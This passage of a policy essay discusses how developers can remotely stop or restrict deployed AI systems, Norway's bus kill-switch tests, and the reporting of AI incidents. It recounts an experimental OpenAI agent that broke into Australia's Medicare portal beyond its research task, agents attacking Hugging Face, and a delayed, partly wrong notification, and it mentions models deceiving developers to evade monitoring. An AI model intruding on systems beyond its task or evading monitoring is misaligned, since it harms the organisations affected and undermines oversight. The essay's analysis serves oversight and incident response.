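A stop command has no effect if it never reaches the terminal, so the developer can give each terminal a signed permission to use the function, with an expiry date, and renew it whenever the terminal connects. If the developer stops renewing the permission, the terminal loses the function on the expiry date, even if the customer blocks the connection.

The permission has to last longer than the usual gap between contacts. With a 30-day permission, a terminal that connects every 30 days would lose the function after a single missed contact. A 60-day permission avoids this, but a customer who blocks the connection just as the developer decides to withdraw the function can keep using it for another 30 to 60 days. The developer could set a shorter period for dangerous functions and let harmless ones run indefinitely. For example, the assistant might need a new permission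 every week to change pump settings but none to search the manual.

Expiry creates a new way for the system to fail. If the developer's renewal server is down for a week, terminals worldwide will lose the ability to change pump settings, and if the developer goes bankrupt, they may never get it back. An independent organisation could hold a spare signing key for such cases. The terminal also needs a clock its owner can't set back and software its owner can't edit to skip the check.

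### When a device loses contact

A device that loses contact can stop, continue as before or continue with fewer functions. Suppose 2 percent of devices that have been offline for a month lack the fix for a serious fault. Stopping all such devices protects one user in 50 and takes a working system from the other 49. Stopping them all is worthwhile only if the fault would do at least 50 times as much harm as the loss of the system.

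A translation app on a tourist's phone will rarely meet that test. It should keep working and show how old its model is, though it might disable translation of medicine labels until it has checked for an update.

If a system adjusts a hospital patient's drug doses, a fault or a sudden stop could be fatal. When it loses contact, the system could stop adjusting doses, keep giving the last dose a doctor approved and alert a nurse. This requires staff who can take over, so the hospital should arrange for them before it starts using the system.

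Stopping a self-driving car on a motorway could kill someone, but preventing a parked one from starting is safe. A car that loses contact should therefore finish its trip or pull over safely, and start another automated trip only once it has checked in. It also needs a grace period so that a minute in a tunnel doesn't count as lost contact.

Restricting a device's functions will also usually be better than stopping it completely, because if a device shuts down whenever it loses contact, an attacker can disable it by jamming its radio.

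### Who gains power from remote control

Developers have strong reasons to have some way of stopping their systems remotely. Without one, a developer that learned its assistant was changing pump pressures might have to wait for thousands of customers to act. Faults in AI systems can also spread too quickly for people to respond one site at a time.

But the same command would let a supplier shut down a plant during a payment dispute. An attacker who stole the signing key could stop all 50,000 terminals, and a government could order the supplier to do so, which is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The danger increases when many organisations depend on one supplier. Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, warns that a digital attack on a single bus supplier could disable a significant part of the country's fleet. Its *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav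 til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) includes an estimate that by 2033, without new measures, about 60 percent of Norway's buses will come from countries with which it has no security cooperation.

Developers can reduce this power without giving up remote control. The system could let the repair company disable pump control on its own but require a second signature from the customer to stop the whole assistant. It could also limit any single key to stopping 500 terminals an hour. An attack noticed after two hours would then have stopped only 1,000 terminals. A genuine emergency stop would take 100 hours at that rate, so the second signature should also lift the limit.

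### Ruter's tests of electric buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested how much control a manufacturer has over its buses. It took two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL, into an isolated space inside a mountain. Both buses have human drivers, but their makers' update links raise the same problem as a link to a remote AI system.

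Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong has direct access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. Yutong can reach the battery and power supply controls over a mobile connection that uses a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong uses, but the platform's provider has since addressed them.

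Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* points out that Ruter did not report any evidence that Yutong had tried to control a bus. The cameras had no internet connection. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reported that, according to the Norwegians, nobody could use the link to steer a bus into an accident. A news agency story in Newsday said of the buses that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". This is a stronger claim than Ruter's, which was that the manufacturer could do so "in theory".

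Yutong has called remote intervention technically impossible, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Ruter's account of the connection, although Ruter did not report an actual shutdown.

The test also provides little evidence about whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. A bus industry statement published by transport.no (2025) objected that a new European bus would have had many of the same components as the Yutong. This is a fair criticism, since the VDL bus may have lacked remote updates only because it was older. The transport ministry agrees that any modern bus could have these vulnerabilities, but it cites the view of Norway's National Security Authority that there are more opportunities for interference when almost the whole supply chain is in a country outside Norway's security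 partnerships. The ministry's paper describes a direct Chinese cyberattack on China's own vehicle brands as unlikely.

Evidence from Denmark is weaker because nobody tested a bus. The consultancy EY reviewed questionnaires and documents for Movia, the country's largest public transport company, and found no documented reason to single out Chinese buses. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia still plans to tighten its security.

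Some Finnish operators have disconnected their Yutong buses from the network and can no longer diagnose faults remotely. MTV Uutiset reported that warranty repairs might also suffer. Removing the SIM card may not be enough to isolate a bus. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) explain in *ITS Norway mener* that Ruter only suggested isolating the communication module and didn't demonstrate removing the card. Signals could still arrive through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite or a hidden electronic SIM. In *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, asked the country's roads authority to study whether buses can run without a network connection over time, with results due by 1 February 2027.

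Ruter preferred to keep the connection and control it locally. It is developing firewalls and a way to hold updates for inspection before they reach the bus. But Breivik and Tjomsland note that the manufacturer encrypts the update process, so an operator may be able to delay an update but not read it. A customer using an AI model would have a similar problem even if the model were unencrypted, because reading billions of parameters wouldn't show how the model behaves. The customer would have to test the model instead.

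### Why nobody can recall released weights

None of these controls works on weights that anyone can download. The developer can include an expiry date or a stop command in the accompanying software, but a user can remove it or run the weights with different software. Deleting the original download page stops new downloads from it but leaves existing copies in place. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for those models.

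The developer can still reach people who want the model to work well. It can publish a warning, release a corrected version or a separate filter, and ask hosting sites to remove or label the faulty files. If it stops supporting the old version, many companies will eventually switch. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to switch, and may prefer the old version because of its fault.

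Other developers can use the released weights to prepare defences against attacks. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to get past the safeguards of a company's commercial model. The company withdraws its model, obtains a copy of the leaked one and uses it to train better detection before restoring service.

A developer that is unsure about a model's risks can offer it through its own service first and decide later whether to publish the weights, because it can't take them back once they are published. Waiting delays researchers and companies that need their own copy, and it won't reveal every danger, since people can retrain downloaded weights in ways the developer's service doesn't allow.

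## Exchanging information with deployers, authorities and other developers

Without telemetry, a developer knows only what others tell it about how its system behaves. Staff at an air-gapped refinery have to contact the developer themselves, and a company that downloaded a model has to decide that a dangerous error is worth reporting to people it doesn't know. The developer also needs to pass information on to others. If its assistant raises the pressure in one plant's pump without permission, it needs to tell every plant using the same version.

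A single customer usually can't see that its incident is part of a pattern. At the rate assumed earlier, the repair assistant would change the pressure of about 15 pumps in 300 days. Most affected sites would see this once and might well blame a technician. Only someone who received all 15 reports would notice that they described the same fault.

### What a deployer should report

A site manager might write, "The AI changed a pump setting on Tuesday and we had a leak." The developer can't do much with this without knowing which version the terminal was running, whether a technician asked for the change, and whether the leak came first. A useful report has six parts.

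| Part of the report | Example | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2 with the compressed model, guard model 1.8 | Run the same version, and find the other terminals that have it |
| Setting | Cooling pump, terminal offline for two days, assistant allowed to change settings | Recreate the conditions |
| Sequence of events | 09:00 technician asks for the pressure, 09:05 assistant sets it to 9 bar, 09:20 seal leaks | See whether the assistant acted before the harm occurred |
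| Harm | One failed seal, nobody hurt, pump stopped for six hours | Decide how urgent the fault is and whether a law requires a report |
| Preserved evidence | Log entries 8,114 to 8,134 and the pump controller's own log | Check the manager's account |
| Contact | The shift engineer, and someone who can approve the release of text | Ask questions |

The deployer should preserve the evidence by copying the terminal's entries before it writes the report. The terminal overwrites entries after about 64 days, and a technician who resets it to get back to work may destroy them the same day. If restrictions on exporting personal data prevent the deployer from sending the copies, it can keep them on site.

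The rest can arrive in stages. Within an hour, the refinery could phone in the version, what the assistant did and whether it is still doing it, then supply the details over the following week. The developer needs someone available to take that call at any hour. It should also tell the refinery what it found, because people who report a fault and never hear back are less likely to report the next one.

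Deployers also have reasons to keep quiet. A report might reveal, for example, that the site had switched off the guard model. The contract can set reporting deadlines and promise that the developer won't punish a deployer for an honest mistake that the deployer reports promptly. That promise shouldn't cover deliberate misuse.

### Legal duties to report

Some of this exchange is compulsory or soon will be. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. An assistant that controls pumps at a waterworks might count as high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but one that only answers questions in a furniture factory probably wouldn't. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as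 machinery.

The act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for its signatories. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A small model built to fit on a field terminal would usually fall outside both laws.

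| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | The deployer tells the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately after identifying a serious incident | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems | The developer tells the authority in the country where the incident occurred | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
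| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A developer that signed the code tells the EU's AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
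| New York, RAISE Act | The developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |

Nearly all these deadlines, like those in the American crash-reporting rule, start only when somebody learns of the incident. The EU tries to correct this weakness through post-market monitoring, which requires developers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life.

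Post-market monitoring assumes more access than any other duty. At the refinery, the developer would depend on the monthly package that the security officer releases. The act partly allows for this, since developers may use data from deployers. It also requires developers and deployers to keep logs only if they control them, generally for at least six months. Six months of entries take up about 730 MB, so the terminals' 256 MB buffer would be too small.

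Developers of high-risk systems may also need a customer's logs to tell whether they have to report an incident, because the duty applies once they establish that their system caused it or probably did. The act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't help a developer in Anthropic's position with Claude Gov.

The code of practice suits a remote developer better. It asks developers to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, and to give deployers and users a way to report them. A developer can do both without telemetry, even if it has published its model's weights.

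SB 53 places no reporting duty on deployers. Most incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which a developer might hear about from the news. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer is unlikely to discover such deception on a machine whose records it never receives. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, for which they already have the data.

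### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Later that year the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them into a timeline. Times here are Australian, so the breach is dated 19 June, while accounts that use American or universal time date it 18 June.

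| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
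| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |

The breach went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after learning of it. The government then took five and a half days to close the portal.

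OpenAI's monitoring caused the first delay. The agent was experimental and lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had given it a research question about public spending on medicines. Nobody noticed what it had done until OpenAI reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agent was running in OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI had the records and did not need anyone else's permission to check them. A developer whose agent did the same thing on a customer's hardware might never find out.

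OpenAI chose to delay the notification. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That aim is reasonable, but OpenAI could have warned the agency first and investigated afterwards. The agency's vulnerable portal stayed online in the meantime. Kwon conceded at the hearing that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that without the email, the breach might never have been discovered.

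OpenAI had also sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Kwon explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The agency's technical staff handled it but initially rated its impact as low. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, heard nothing for five days. A developer should keep an up-to-date contact at the national cyber agency of every country where its systems operate, and write to that agency as well as the affected organisation.

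The email also appears to have been wrong about credentials, such as passwords or keys. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed them, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia*, which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In both accounts, OpenAI found no sign of access to patients' records. Early reports will often contain mistakes like the one about credentials, which is a good reason to label each finding as confirmed or provisional and to send corrections to everyone who received the first version.

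Publicity also caused friction. While the agency was still investigating, its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. A short delay in publishing gives an organisation time to repair its systems before other attackers learn of the flaw, but if the delay is long, other organisations with the same flaw go unwarned.

OpenAI has since started monitoring training runs in real time. Kwon told the committee that this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A single case reported by OpenAI is limited evidence, but it suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

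Searching old records is expensive. By October, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 GPUs, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

The American deadlines would have shortened only the notification delay. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. But SB 53 probably didn't apply, since nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. Even if it had applied, the report would have gone to an office in California, and the law wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything.

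Australia is now considering its own requirement for companies to report AI incidents. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" the requirement, although some headlines announced that Australia would impose it. The government has firmer plans for a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and for an AI bill in 2027.

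Until such a law passes, companies can choose whether to report, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Both said they would welcome a duty to report. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so most of the public evidence about the breach still comes from OpenAI and the released emails.

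### Sharing among developers and institutes

Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

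An agreement like this could help when someone spreads misuse across several companies' models. But the Forum doesn't publish what its members exchange, so outsiders can't tell how often they use the agreement or whether a warning has stopped an attack. OpenAI's lead from WhatsApp shows that companies share some warnings, but not that the Forum's agreement played any part.

Several things discourage members from sharing more. A detailed description of how to get past a safeguard can be used to do it, so a company that shares one has to trust its competitors' security. A company may also worry that a candid report will be used against it in a lawsuit. Competition law is less of an obstacle to describing a technical flaw than to discussing prices or agreeing to delay a product, but lawyers who are unsure what the law allows will tend to advise against sharing. Developers outside the Forum,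 including the Chinese ones, don't receive its warnings.

Governments cooperate through their national AI institutes, which test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Australia, founded an international network in November 2024. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024, and the network has run joint exercises to compare its members' methods.

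Testing a model before release is very different from passing on news of an incident, though. An institute may have promised a company confidentiality, or may hold classified results that it can't send abroad. It may also be slow to hear of incidents in its own country. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The *Terms of Reference* for Australia's review, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, mention the country's work towards common international standards for incident reporting. If governments agree on such standards, a developer could send the same report to several countries.

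### The US-China incident channel

China doesn't belong to the institutes' network, and its relations with the United States make it difficult to exchange even simple warnings. The two governments held talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

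Interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip export controls out of it. Within a week, both governments announced that they would set up a channel. The White House said it was for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing called them "AI incidents". Neither announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defined an incident.

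The definition of an incident would determine how often the United States and China used the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the breach would have qualified under Triolo's test but not under Chan's. OpenAI alone found more than 100 organisations to notify worldwide, so Triolo's test could produce frequent alerts, while Chan's might produce none for years.

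Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't share incidents it doesn't know about. In the US, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would only partly meet this need, because they are state laws with fairly high thresholds.

Secrecy is probably the hardest problem. An American alert that an agent had entered a Chinese server would reveal what the agent could do and which flaw it had used. The Chinese government would also have to decide whether to believe the intrusion was accidental. But staying silent could be worse if Chinese investigators found the intrusion themselves and took it for a deliberate attack.

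By mid-November the channel was still a plan. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). A week later, public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips over Chinese objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

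Until the channel opens, an American developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's server in Shanghai will have to decide for itself whom to tell, how soon, and at which address, much as OpenAI had to in August.
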